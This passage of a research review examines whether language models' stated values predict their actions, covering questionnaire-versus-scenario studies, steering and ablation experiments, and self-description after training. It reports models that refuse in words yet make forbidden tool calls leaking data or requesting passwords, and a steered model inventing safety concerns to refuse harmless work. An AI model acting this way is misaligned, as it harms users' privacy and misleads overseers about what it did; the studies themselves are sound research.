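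*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and 47 people in the United States. They first filled in a standard questionnaire about Schwartz's ten basic values, which asks respondents how much they resemble the people in short descriptions. They then read situations taken from Reddit posts asking for advice, and picked one of four actions that expressed different values. Each person answered a little over 100 of the 15,000 questions, which covered 3,000 situations. The correlation between the values in the questionnaire and the values in the choices was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models.

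Each of these correlations compares scores for only ten values, so the difference between 0.41 and 0.32 means little. The human figure also doesn't measure whether people live by their values, because the participants were answering a survey about strangers' problems. The study does show that the two ways of asking produce quite different results for the same respondent.

Rewording the prompts changed the models' questionnaire scores by about 9% on average but their scenario choices by only 2.5%, which is some reason to prefer the scenarios as a measurement. However, the ten models' scenario choices were almost identical, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between every pair. This could mean that the models share values, or only that they have learned the same idea of good advice.

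Even in the privacy example, the action can be an answer to a question. Chen, Yu and Hu (2026), in *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, compared models' attitudes to privacy with their "data-sharing actions", which they measured with a questionnaire about accepting data sharing. Some other gaps are between two sets of choices, so trusting choices over statements can't settle them. For example, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in one-off decision tasks than in strategic games.

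### Whether preferences carry over into later work

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) measured models' preferences first and then looked for their effects in separate tasks (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*). They took 72 possible recipients of donations and asked five leading models which one they preferred in each of the 2,556 pairs. They also asked the models to rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 (1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated).

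When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the models' recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about less preferred recipients. This advice would have had a consequence if a real person had followed it, so it is closer to an action than a choice about Veronica and Flora is. But "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" call for much the same judgement, so it isn't surprising that the answers agree.

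The models' preferences hardly affected how well they performed. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would send money to a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks, in which agents could run commands and search the web. The agents' tool calls were real steps in those tasks, though the donations were fictional. This test compared only the five most and five least preferred recipients, so it could have missed a small effect.

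Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a similar test with seven models. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in various countries, and used the choices to rank the outcomes. The rankings predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund one of the outcomes if the model won. A panel of other models compared the entries without knowing which outcome each one would fund. The entry written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

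When the prompt urged the models to try hard, their writing won 77% of the time, so they could have written better. They also took some account of the prize, because work for a plainly harmful cause won only 40% of the time against work with no cause attached. Their ranking of outcomes looked like a set of values when they chose between pairs, but it seems to have had no detectable influence on the quality of their writing.

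*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a possible exception, in which how long models persisted in an agentic task leading to a donation depended on who would receive it. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may overwhelm their preferences when a user needs a task done well. If so, a preference could be an operative value when a model gives advice but make almost no difference when it carries out a task. Whether a state passes the causal criterion would then depend on which choices the researchers test.

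Researchers also label similar choices differently. Slama and colleagues call a model's picks between two entities its stated preferences, while the LessWrong post treats picks between two tasks as revealed preferences. Shen and colleagues count a pick between two sentences as an action. So a reader told only that "stated and revealed preferences diverge" doesn't know what the researchers compared.

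### Gaps that come from the answer options

Most of these studies force a model to pick an option even if it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using 24 models and 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. It measured stated preferences by asking which of two values is more important, and revealed preferences by asking models to choose between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas. Each action favoured some values over others, and the choices had no consequences. The study then ranked the 16 values from each set of answers and correlated the two rankings.

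In the forced version, the model had to choose one of the two values or actions. In the expanded version, it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depends. Mahajan and colleagues left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

With a forced choice on both sides, the correlations varied widely between models. Allowing neutral answers only for the stated preferences raised the correlations markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. Allowing neutral answers on both sides lowered many of them to around zero or below.

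The rise occurs because letting a model answer "equal" or "depends" removes noise from its ranking. Suppose a model puts privacy above creativity but has no view on whether justice matters more than respect. If it must choose in both cases, its answer about justice and respect will depend on something trivial, such as which word came first, yet will count as much in the ranking as its answer about privacy. Models gave neutral answers to the abstract questions between 48% and 100% of the time, so forcing them to choose would have added a lot of noise. The priorities a model states when it could stay neutral seem to predict its choices much better than those it states only because it must choose.

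The correlation fell because some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. If a model answers "depends" to 95% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 are left for ranking 16 values, and the order may be mostly chance. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but the remaining rankings could still rest on very few answers. A correlation near zero here doesn't mean that the model says one thing and does another. A model that answers "it depends" to both the general question and the dilemma is being consistent, but this method discards those answers.

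The same models can appear to have a large gap, a small gap or no relation between words and choices, depending on which answers the researchers allow. Gu and colleagues forced a choice when measuring both words and actions, and Shen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues forced one when measuring actions, so some of the gaps they found may come from the format. The format may not explain every gap, because the correlation was still only 0.7 in one of the better cases where neutral answers were allowed.

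The right format for an agent is also not obvious. The agent with the contact list can't just answer "it depends", because it will either upload the file or not, so the forced dilemma is the better comparison. But if the agent can stop and ask the firm what to do, a neutral answer is a real option, and a test that forbids neutral answers will misrepresent how the agent behaves.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. A few models' choices became more consistent with their rankings, but many, including the Claude models, became less consistent.

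One remedy for the format problem is to use the same options in both conditions. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a situation to a model and asks what is right, then separately puts the model in the situation as the agent. The lettered options are identical both times, so they can't explain a difference between the answers.

### Refusing in words and acting through tools

The clearest conflicts between words and actions involve tool calls. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between what models judge to be right and what they do widens sharply once they work as agents.

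In *MPCI-Bench*, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied this with a case much like the contact list. They wrote 1,026 pairs of situations in which someone might share a photograph, with sharing appropriate in only one of each pair. Models first judged a bare description of each situation, then a story in which sharing the picture would help to finish a task, and then a record of an agent using email and messaging tools. GPT-4o judged 96% of the bare descriptions and 84% of the stories correctly. When shown the agent's record, it identified about 90% of the inappropriate transfers, judging by its published precision and recall. But when the researchers asked it to complete the task, it leaked the image in 90% of the inappropriate cases.

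The workspace was simulated, so no photograph reached anyone. The two prompts also differed, since one was a question about whether the transfer was appropriate and the other was an instruction to finish the task. The model could tell that the transfer was wrong, but it may not have considered this when it wasn't asked.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared what models wrote with the tools they called in the same run. They gave six leading models harmful requests in six fields, including medicine, finance and law, along with fake tools that returned invented personal data. Across 17,420 runs, including some with legitimate requests, they checked whether the model called a forbidden tool and whether its final message refused the request. Every model sometimes called a forbidden tool and refused the request in the same run. In one run, a model wrote that it had to follow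 data protection protocols while it queried and exported clinical data.

How often a model refused and still made a forbidden call depended on the model and its instructions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7%. When the instructions told models to check that each action was authorised, the share of runs with both a refusal and a forbidden call fell to about 5% across all the models.

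Some of these cases are less contradictory than they look. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message that came after all the tool calls, and counted it as a refusal only if it revealed none of the planted personal data. A model could therefore have looked up the records, seen what they contained and declined to pass them on. It would then have refused to share the records, not to look them up, though looking them up may still be a serious breach.

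Beliefs matter here as well. In one run, Claude recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it, but requested four passwords and keys anyway. It reasoned that the tools' own access controls would check whether the user had permission, and the controls did block the request. An observer who saw only the call would have missed Claude's belief about the controls, and might have concluded that the model didn't care about security.

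In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared separate runs of five open-weight models. They wrote 384 harmful requests in matched versions, some for ordinary chat and some for a model with tools. The models refused 44 to 76% of the requests in chat. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call in the standard version with tools. Simple functions checked each call's name and arguments against 20 forbidden actions, so the test needed no real bank or hospital. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also found that open-weight models often refuse in text but still call the tool.

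Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure does not show that it is careful. The matched requests also differed in wording, because the versions with tools specified which ones to use. Some of the divergence could come from that difference.

Austin's point suggests another reason for the divergence. In a chat, help consists of text, so a model refuses by writing "I can't help with that" and stopping. A model with tools can write the same sentence and still do what the user asked, so refusing also requires not making the tool call. Gupta and colleagues note that developers train and test refusals mostly on text, and a model may have learned to write the sentence without learning not to act. They found that an internal signal linked to refusal in chat was weaker before unsafe tool calls, but restoring it prevented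 only some of those calls.

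## Does changing a model's internal states move its words and its actions together?

When a model refuses a request in words but makes the forbidden tool call anyway, one internal state might produce the refusal and another the call. Alternatively, a single state might affect the wording strongly and the call weakly. Researchers can't tell which is true from the outputs alone, but they can change an internal state and check whether both outputs change with it.

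### Three possible arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, one state drives both the model's words and its actions. The state that makes an agent keep the contact list on the firm's computer also makes the model say that it values privacy. Alternatively, one state may drive both but affect them differently, so that moderate activity is enough to make the model say it values privacy but not enough to stop it from uploading the list. Finally, separate states may drive words and actions, as with the invented states V and S, where removing V mostly affected how the model handled the data and removing S mostly affected what it said about its values.

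| Arrangement | If researchers steer | If researchers ablate |
|---|---|---|
| One state drives both | Both outputs change in the same direction | Both weaken |
| One state, read out differently | Both may change, but by different amounts, and one may hardly change | Removing the state weakens both; removing a later part of one readout weakens only that output |
| Separate states | Each direction changes only its own output | Each removal weakens only its own output |

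Real results can fit more than one of these rows. A single direction that changes both outputs might be a mixture of two separate states, since adding V and S would also change both. Two directions that each change only one output might act late in the network, after the model has used one earlier state in two different ways.

Kocielnik and colleagues also suggest that a questionnaire and a task may put a model in such different conditions that its responses to the two aren't about the same thing. Steering helps here because researchers can add the same direction to the model's internal states, at a matched strength, in both settings.

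### Risk-taking in questionnaires and in games

Kocielnik and colleagues studied four open-weight chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1, OLMo-3 and Ministral-3. They measured behaviour with two games that psychologists use with people. In the Columbia Card Task, the model is told how many of 32 face-down cards are loss cards, how much a gain card adds and how much a loss card subtracts. It then gives the number of cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost. The model gives the number of pumps it would make in advance.

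The researchers measured self-report with two questionnaires. One has 44 items about general personality and never mentions risk. They combined its scores into a profile typical of people who take risks, which includes high extraversion and low conscientiousness. The other asks how likely the respondent would be to do each of 30 risky things. In both the games and the questionnaires, the researchers read the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers instead of sampling answers.

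The experiment used nine methods to build steering directions, which differ mainly in where the contrast between risky and cautious comes from. Two methods contrasted instructions to take risks in the game, such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", with instructions to be careful. Two others used no such text. They sorted game situations by how much risk the model itself would take, then contrasted its activations where it would take more risk with those where it would take less. The other five used descriptions of a person, either as a risk-taker or in terms of broad personality traits.

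The researchers measured each effect in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. They counted an effect as clear if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random effect, in the intended direction. Each "cell" is one combination of method, model and test.

| Source of the direction | Clear effect on behaviour | Typical size | Clear effect on self-report | Typical size |
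|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a person | 0 of 40 cells | 0.4 to 0.7 | 31 of 40 cells | 6.6 to 8.9 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 cells | 42.1 | Weak and inconsistent | 1.8 |
| Instructions for the game | 11 of 16 cells | 6.2 | 24 of 32 cells | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |

Steering a model to describe itself as a risk-taker did not make it turn over more cards, and steering it to turn over more cards barely changed how it described itself. Steering at up to eight times the standard strength still did not make its words and actions move together. This looks like the last row of the earlier table, where words and actions depend on separate states.

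Steering directions derived from instructions moved both self-report and behaviour, so they seem to be an exception. But an instruction to flip as many cards as possible conveys the idea of a large number as well as an attitude to risk. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for surface features such as quantities, the wording of the task and the format of the answer, and removed them from the steering directions. The directions from instructions then kept about 65% of their effect on self-report but only 32% of their effect on behaviour, and the remaining effect on behaviour did not pass the threshold at any dose.

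It's debatable how much of the lost effect was superficial. In both games, taking more risk means naming a bigger number, so removing the idea of quantity could remove part of the choice itself. But directions from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same removal, so there is a way to change these choices that doesn't depend much on those cues.

It is less clear what those choice directions represent. A direction built from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, which would be strange if it represented a general willingness to take risks. The situations the researchers sorted also differed in features such as the number of loss cards, so the direction might track how favourable a board looks. Adding it would then be like persuading someone that the odds are better than they are. That person would turn over more cards but would have no reason to describe their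 attitude to risk differently. In Davidson's terms, the steering might have changed the belief behind the choice but not the attitude.

If so, the experiment shows less about values than it first seems to. The result for descriptions of a person doesn't have this problem, because those directions did change the models' self-reports and still had no clear effect on behaviour in any of 40 attempts. But the games may also be poor measures of a general attitude to risk. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study in which people's answers to different risk questionnaires agreed, while their behaviour in any one risk game was only weakly related to those answers or to their behaviour in other games.

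### Steering words and actions in opposite directions

If one direction mainly moves behaviour and another mainly moves self-report, researchers can combine them. Let $b$ be a direction that moves behaviour and $r$ one that moves self-report, both of length one. Kocielnik and colleagues used

$$v = \mathrm{normalise}\big[(1-\beta)\,b + s\,\beta\,r\big],$$

where $\beta$, between 0.3 and 0.7, sets how much the self-report direction contributes, and $s$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. With $s = +1$, both parts push towards risk or both push towards caution. With $s = -1$, the researchers reverse the self-report part, so it pushes against the other.

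When the parts agreed, self-report and behaviour moved the same way in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed one part, self-report and behaviour moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases (69 to 89% depending on the model). A model may then describe itself as more cautious while betting more, or as bolder while betting less.

This would be impossible if a single state drove both outputs in the same way and the researchers could change nothing else. It is less surprising given the earlier results, because the researchers chose directions that strongly moved one output and had little effect on the other. Even so, the rate at which they could set the two outputs against each other fell by about 4 percentage points for each extra unit that a behaviour direction moved self-report the same way. The two outputs are therefore only weakly connected in these models.

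Kocielnik and colleagues also tested how far the steering directions for behaviour and self-report depend on each other. They first removed whatever each direction had in common with the directions for the other output, before adding it to the model. The edited directions kept between 92 and 102% of their effect, so the directions for behaviour and self-report have very little in common at the point where researchers add them.

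In a more drastic test, they added a direction as usual but ablated other directions from the model's activations at every layer and token. This also removes activity that the steering causes later in the network. The losses were much larger. Directions from instructions kept 61% of their effect on behaviour, and those from the model's own choices kept 40%. Directions from descriptions of a person kept only 32 to 38% of their effect on self-report.

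These larger losses show that two directions can be almost unrelated where they enter the network and still depend on the same later processing. The same could be true of a direction for behaviour and a direction for self-report. But the losses came from ablating other directions for the *same* output, so they don't directly show that words and actions share any processing.

Any shared processing might have little to do with risk and might just help the model produce a number, since every test in the study asks for an answer on a numerical scale. When the researchers ablated the twelve surface directions from the activations while the models filled in questionnaires, steering lost nearly all its effect. Ablating the same number of random directions did almost nothing. But ablating the surface directions also changed the models' answers without steering, so it may have disrupted how they use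 a rating scale.

### When training on choices changes self-description

Another experiment on risk had nearly the opposite result. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B to always pick the risky option, or always the safe one, in various invented scenarios. The researchers never labelled the risky option in the training examples. When they later asked the model about itself, it described itself as risky or safe, consistent with its training.

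Wang and colleagues then limited the training to one layer and found that the new component added almost the same vector to the activations whatever the text was about, much as a steering vector does. They also trained a single steering vector to produce the risky or safe choices, leaving the model's weights unchanged. This vector changed the model's self-descriptions too, about as well as the full training did. They suggest that the model already had a general representation of risk, which many of its internal mechanisms use, and that training found a vector that activates it.

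*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended this to a model trained to write insecure code. With a vector trained on the code examples, 87% of the model's answers about its own code matched its training, compared with 85% for the trained model itself. But the vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and swapping them lowered the figure to between 10 and 22%. This suggests that each vector links one kind of behaviour to a description of it, and that the models have no single general state for describing themselves accurately.

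One likely reason choices carried over to self-description here and not in the games is the range of the training examples. A vector that has to work across many scenarios described in words can most easily capture what they have in common, which is risk, while a contrast between card boards can rely on something much narrower. The models and the ways of building the vectors also differed.

The questions may also have been easier to influence. For one question, Bozoukov and colleagues asked the model to say in a single word whether it prefers risk or safety. A vector that makes the idea of risk more prominent could make "risk" a more likely answer without changing any attitude. Wang and colleagues' results give this some support, since the words promoted by one of their "safe" vectors included "cautious" and "lowering". Answering 30 questions about particular risky activities is probably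 a harder test.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the result for risk as partly a case of introspection. But the same representation of risk could influence both the choice and the description without the model having any access to how it chooses. The result still counts against the view that words and actions always have separate sources, because the researchers trained a vector only on choices and it changed both.

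### A preference direction learned from choices

The preference probe in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* is a stronger example of a direction that affects choice. To steer Gemma-3-27B while it read two tasks, the researchers added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Varying the steering changed how often the model picked a given task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The method worked even when one task was harmful and the other wasn't.

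The same direction also changed what the model said. With negative steering, it refused harmless requests and made up safety concerns as justification. With positive steering, it turned away work that it described as beneath it. Its rating of its own willingness to do a task went from 0 out of 10 to 12 out of 10. These are a few chosen examples, not a systematic measurement, but they are closer to avowals than a forced choice between tasks is. The probe learned the direction entirely from choices, but steering along that direction affected the model's choices, its willingness and the attitude it expressed.

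The model refused work at both extremes, so the direction doesn't simply make it say yes. Having the model play different characters shows that the direction doesn't determine what the model favours either.

A *persona* is a character that a model adopts. Most chatbots default to a helpful assistant, but a prompt or training can set a different persona. The researchers gave Gemma six others, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel character called Damien Kross. The probe was trained only on the default assistant's choices, but steering along the probe's direction changed what every persona chose. On average, a given task's share of choices rose from about 5% to about 95%.

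The probe also predicted each persona's preferences better than the assistant's own preferences did. The cruel character's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), but the probe's predictions for that character correlated positively with its real preferences (0.24). This correlation is weak, but it suggests that the model partly uses the same direction to represent the two personas' different likes. On open-ended questions, positive steering made the cruel character crueller, while the default assistant's answers stayed at the bottom of the evilness scale.

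This resembles the arrangement in which one state has different effects depending on how the model reads it out. The direction seems to mean something like "good, from the point of view of the current character", which may be another reason why a model's words and actions conflict. A question about privacy might bring out the helpful assistant, while a task with tools and a deadline might bring out a character more like a hurried contractor. The model could then state one priority and act on another while using the same preference direction both times.

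Personas do not always share enough for a probe trained on one to work on another. The researchers also trained a cruel persona into the weights of Qwen-3.5-122B, a much larger model, instead of setting it with a prompt. The default assistant's probe barely predicted this persona's preferences (−0.10), and the persona's probe did no better on the default assistant's preferences (0.05).

Steering also failed in Qwen, the larger model. It changed the rate of choosing a task by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, even though the probe predicted preferences slightly better in Qwen. Increasing the steering strength up to fortyfold didn't help. The test used only ten pairs of tasks at each layer, and Qwen's design may have contributed, since it sends each token through only some of its components. Whatever the reason, the largest steering effect comes from only one model.

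### Directions learned from statements

Researchers have also derived directions in a model's activations from statements and looked at what else those directions affect. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements of opinion, such as that abortion should be legal, and asked whether it supported or opposed each. They took the direction along which its activations varied most across the statements. Position along this direction had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's answer.

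Lu and colleagues then steered the model along this direction in other tasks. Steering changed whether the model called a news headline positive or negative. It also changed which of two words the model picked when one was good and the other bad, as with "correct" and "incorrect", but had no clear effect on the choice between "apple" and "banana". It even changed answers to factual questions, including whether one word comes before another in the alphabet, and the model produced false reasoning to support the wrong answer. In open-ended evaluations of controversial claims, steering moved both the model's argument and its conclusion towards support or opposition. The researchers found a similar direction in all eight models they tested.

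This is good evidence that one state can drive many kinds of judgement, so a statement about values need not have a separate source. But every outcome in the study was a judgement expressed in words, and none of the models had to carry out a task or give anything up. The direction may represent agreement more than value, which would explain why it affects simple facts as well as opinions. An agent that uploads a file isn't obviously agreeing with anything, so we can't assume the direction would affect the upload.

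The direction learned from choices in Gemma, like this one, separated true statements from false ones. Both may reflect a single representation of what is good or acceptable. But the two studies used different models, and the similarity could be superficial. Researchers could test this by learning both directions in the same model and trying each on a statement and an enacted task.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared values that a prompt asks for with values that a model expresses unprompted. They had models answer thousands of real user queries, with or without an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten basic values. In each condition, they compared activations for answers that expressed the value with those for answers that didn't, which gave two directions for each value, one with the instruction and one without.

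For a given value, the direction from unprompted answers partly overlapped with the direction from prompted answers, and steering with either changed how models expressed that value. The part specific to unprompted answers made the wording more varied, while the part specific to prompted answers made the model follow instructions more closely, even in translation and in attempts to get around its safety training.

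So the same value can have partly shared and partly separate causes, depending on how it comes to be expressed. Han and colleagues compared two ways of expressing values using questionnaires and written dilemmas, so they didn't compare words with enacted choices. But their finding suggests that a direction built from instructions may make a model more obedient as well as more inclined towards the value. A researcher who saw both the model's words and its actions change could then mistake obedience for a value shared by both.

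### One direction that moves confidence in words and in work

Confidence is the best example here of a state that clearly affects both what a model says and how it works on a task. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) uses "value" in the reinforcement learning sense of how likely the current approach is to succeed, not in the sense of what a model cares about.

Jiang and colleagues created conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as including a dash. They took the difference between Qwen3-8B's activations just before and just after it satisfied the rule, then steered the model along that direction while it worked on competition mathematics. Steering one way made the model more likely to say that its answer would be correct and less likely to stop and change its approach. Steering the other way had the opposite effects. When they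 asked whether the answer would be *incorrect*, the effect on "yes" answers reversed, so the steering wasn't just making the model say yes.

We would expect this result if one state drove both outputs. It shows that a language model's statements and behaviour can share a cause. Confidence might be a special case, though, because a model solving a problem can use an estimate of how well it is doing, and the question about its answer comes during that work. A question about privacy usually comes long before or after the task in which privacy matters.

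The direction also didn't work as a preference. When Jiang and colleagues used it to raise the value of one option in a list, the model didn't choose that option any more often. So a state can connect a model's words with its actions in one respect without affecting which option the model chooses.

### How far steering can settle the question

If changing an internal state doesn't change a model's behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on that state. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that navigate a grid or shop on a simulated website, which take many steps, unlike the single decisions in the card and balloon games. They trained probes to predict from the model's activations which available action would turn out best. In 34 to 58% of decisions in the grid, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a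 worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

Steering along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on what the agents did. Luo and colleagues then built a second direction from how activations naturally change when one option becomes better than another. Steering along this one worked more reliably, especially in later layers. They used the probe to choose which way to steer along the new direction, and this raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452.

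A direction that is good for reading a state can therefore be bad for changing it. This might explain why steering failed in the larger Qwen model even though the probe worked well. It is a weaker objection to the finding that descriptions of a person never changed behaviour in the card and balloon games, because five different methods failed there and the same directions readily changed the questionnaire answers.

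A direction that changes an output is also not necessarily the state that drives it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, from tests of five traits in two models, that many different vectors, including ones at right angles to each other, can have the same effect on behaviour. So two unrelated directions don't necessarily belong to separate states.

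For risk, the directions from instructions and those from the model's own choices both moved behaviour, but each kept about 92% of its effect after the researchers removed what the two had in common. The directions for behaviour and those for self-report were about as separate. The angle between two directions is therefore weak evidence of whether words and actions have different causes. The study's stronger evidence is that most directions affected only words or only actions.

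Steering doesn't show that ordinary prompts change the state, so we can't tell from Kocielnik and colleagues' results how much the models normally use the directions.

When the researchers told Gemma that it adored cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose, and these changes closely tracked the changes in what the model chose (a correlation of 0.95). So prompts do change activity along Gemma's preference direction, and steering shows that such activity can change choices. But when the researchers ablated the direction, 98 to 99% of the model's choices stayed the same, and ablating a random direction changed more of them. Many other directions probably carry the same information, so it is hard to say how much this one contributes to an ordinary choice.

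The same researchers ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring mediation. They showed Gemma two tasks, then showed it the same two in the opposite order, and copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. This reversed the choice in 57% of cases. The copied activations still reversed about 31% of choices when the tasks in the two runs were unrelated, so some of what they carried was only a position, such as "pick the second task". To compare actions with words, researchers would have to swap the same state while the model says which task it likes better.

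Atkinson and colleagues' experiment on fictitious shoppers came closest to this comparison. Choosing and stating relied on similar components only in the models that started from the later stage of training. Whether words and actions share causes therefore seems to depend partly on how far a model's training has gone.

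## Do statements report the causes of choices, or help to cause them?

A model's statement that it values privacy is good evidence of that value if the same internal state produces the statement and makes the model protect people's data, because the model would probably not have made the statement without that state. If the statement and the behaviour have separate causes, as the steering results of Kocielnik and colleagues suggest for attitudes to risk, the model might say the same thing with or without the value.

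### When an avowal is evidence

An avowal *tracks* a value if changing the value's internal state would change the avowal. In the invented figures for the states V and S, the avowal hardly tracks privacy at all, because ablating V, the state representing privacy, lowers the rate of avowal only from 95% to 93%. Suppose someone thinks a model is as likely to have V as to lack it, and then hears the avowal. The probability that the model has V rises from 0.5 only to

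$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.93} \approx 0.505.$$

If ablating V had cut the rate of avowal to 20%, the same sentence would have raised the probability to about 0.83.

The same calculation works for actions. The model protects the data 40% of the time with V and 10% without it. Seeing it protect the data once raises the probability of V from 0.5 to 0.8, so this is much better evidence than the avowal. In this example, an upload is only weak evidence against V. It lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.4, because even a model with V uploads the list 60% of the time.

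In these figures, a model with V ablated stands in for one that never had V, but the two may differ. A developer that cares about privacy might train a model to protect data and, separately, to say that it values privacy. V and S would then tend to occur in the same models, so a model's claim to value privacy would be decent evidence of V even though neither state affects the other. But if later training for speed weakened V, the model would still say that it values privacy.

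### Changing the choices and asking again

Researchers can test whether a model's stated values track its actual ones by changing what it chooses and then asking it about itself. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer, for example, a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one. They then asked a model how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking".

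Plunkett and colleagues see two possible explanations for why the model called itself risk-seeking when its training examples never described it that way. The model may have some access to its own tendency, or training on risky choices may also have instilled a tendency to call itself risk-seeking. In either case, changing the choices changed the self-description. But if training instilled two separate tendencies, later training could change one and leave the other. Wang and colleagues trained a single steering vector on risky choices, and it also changed the model's self-description, which is some evidence that the choices and the self-description have a common cause.

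Another experiment by Betley and colleagues comes closer to testing a goal. They trained a model to play a game in which it must get the other person to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying the word itself. Bozoukov and colleagues repeated this and then asked the model, in several ways, which word it wanted the user to say. After their fullest training, 72% of the answers fitted the goal when the word was "ring", and 68% when it was "spring". This isn't conclusive, because a model that has learned to steer conversations towards rings may also just be more likely to produce the word "ring". *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this kind of self-awareness unreliable unless researchers train for it.

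Whether a model can state a preference may depend on where in the network training stores it. Atkinson and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model learned to choose well for the fictitious shoppers but couldn't report the weights it was using. They then trained new copies in which only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers could change. These copies still chose well, and their reports were much more accurate than when training could also change the later layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that, to report a preference, the network must store it early enough for its existing mechanisms for describing things to use it.

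If so, a model can fail to report a value simply because the relevant state arises too late in the network. In the same study, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters made choices that closely followed the intended weights, but their reports were negatively correlated with those choices. Someone predicting the choices would therefore have done worse by trusting the reports than by ignoring them.

### Does training on self-descriptions discredit them?

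Developers also train models directly on descriptions of the models' own character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version of this method in *Open Character Training* and tried it on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with 11 personas such as sarcastic, loving and nonchalant.

For each persona, the researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model answered prompts with the statements included in its instructions, and the researchers trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 replies to prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography covering its beliefs and values. In one biography, a Llama model with the nonchalant persona wrote that "Llama" was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The smaller model also produced 2,000 conversations with itself, and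 the researchers trained it on all of this text.

Suppose this model later says that it values staying calm. Its training alone does not discredit that statement as evidence of its values, though one could object that the model is repeating its training and would say so whatever it valued. The researchers also trained the model's relaxed way of answering ordinary questions. If training on an output were enough to discredit it as evidence, most of what a chatbot does, including the upload of the contact list, would be worthless as evidence too.

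Maiya and colleagues' results show how far training can shape behaviour. They told models to choose one of two traits and adopt it without saying which they had chosen, and had another model judge which trait each answer showed. They used these choices to rank about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona. They used this method partly because they distrusted self-reports, but the choices it measures were as much a product of training as any self-report.

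The objection is more convincing if it is about how narrow the training was. A developer can teach a model to say "I value privacy" with a few examples that don't require it to handle data differently. Getting a model to protect data in thousands of unfamiliar tasks probably requires something more general, which is a good reason to trust varied conduct over one stock sentence. But a single action can be just as narrow. An agent trained to keep contact lists on the firm's computer might still upload medical records. Statements can also be varied. If a model gives fitting answers to many unfamiliar questions about privacy, including some where the flattering answer isn't obvious, it is harder to explain those answers as a few memorised sentences.

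Training on self-descriptions also seems able to affect more than what a model says about itself. Maiya and colleagues had the original version of a model answer a question, then prompted the trained version with "Tell me more". The ordinary answer already in the conversation tended to make the trained model drop its persona. They measured how well a classifier could identify the persona from the continuation, with a score of 1 for perfect identification.

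| Model | Without training on its own descriptions and conversations | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
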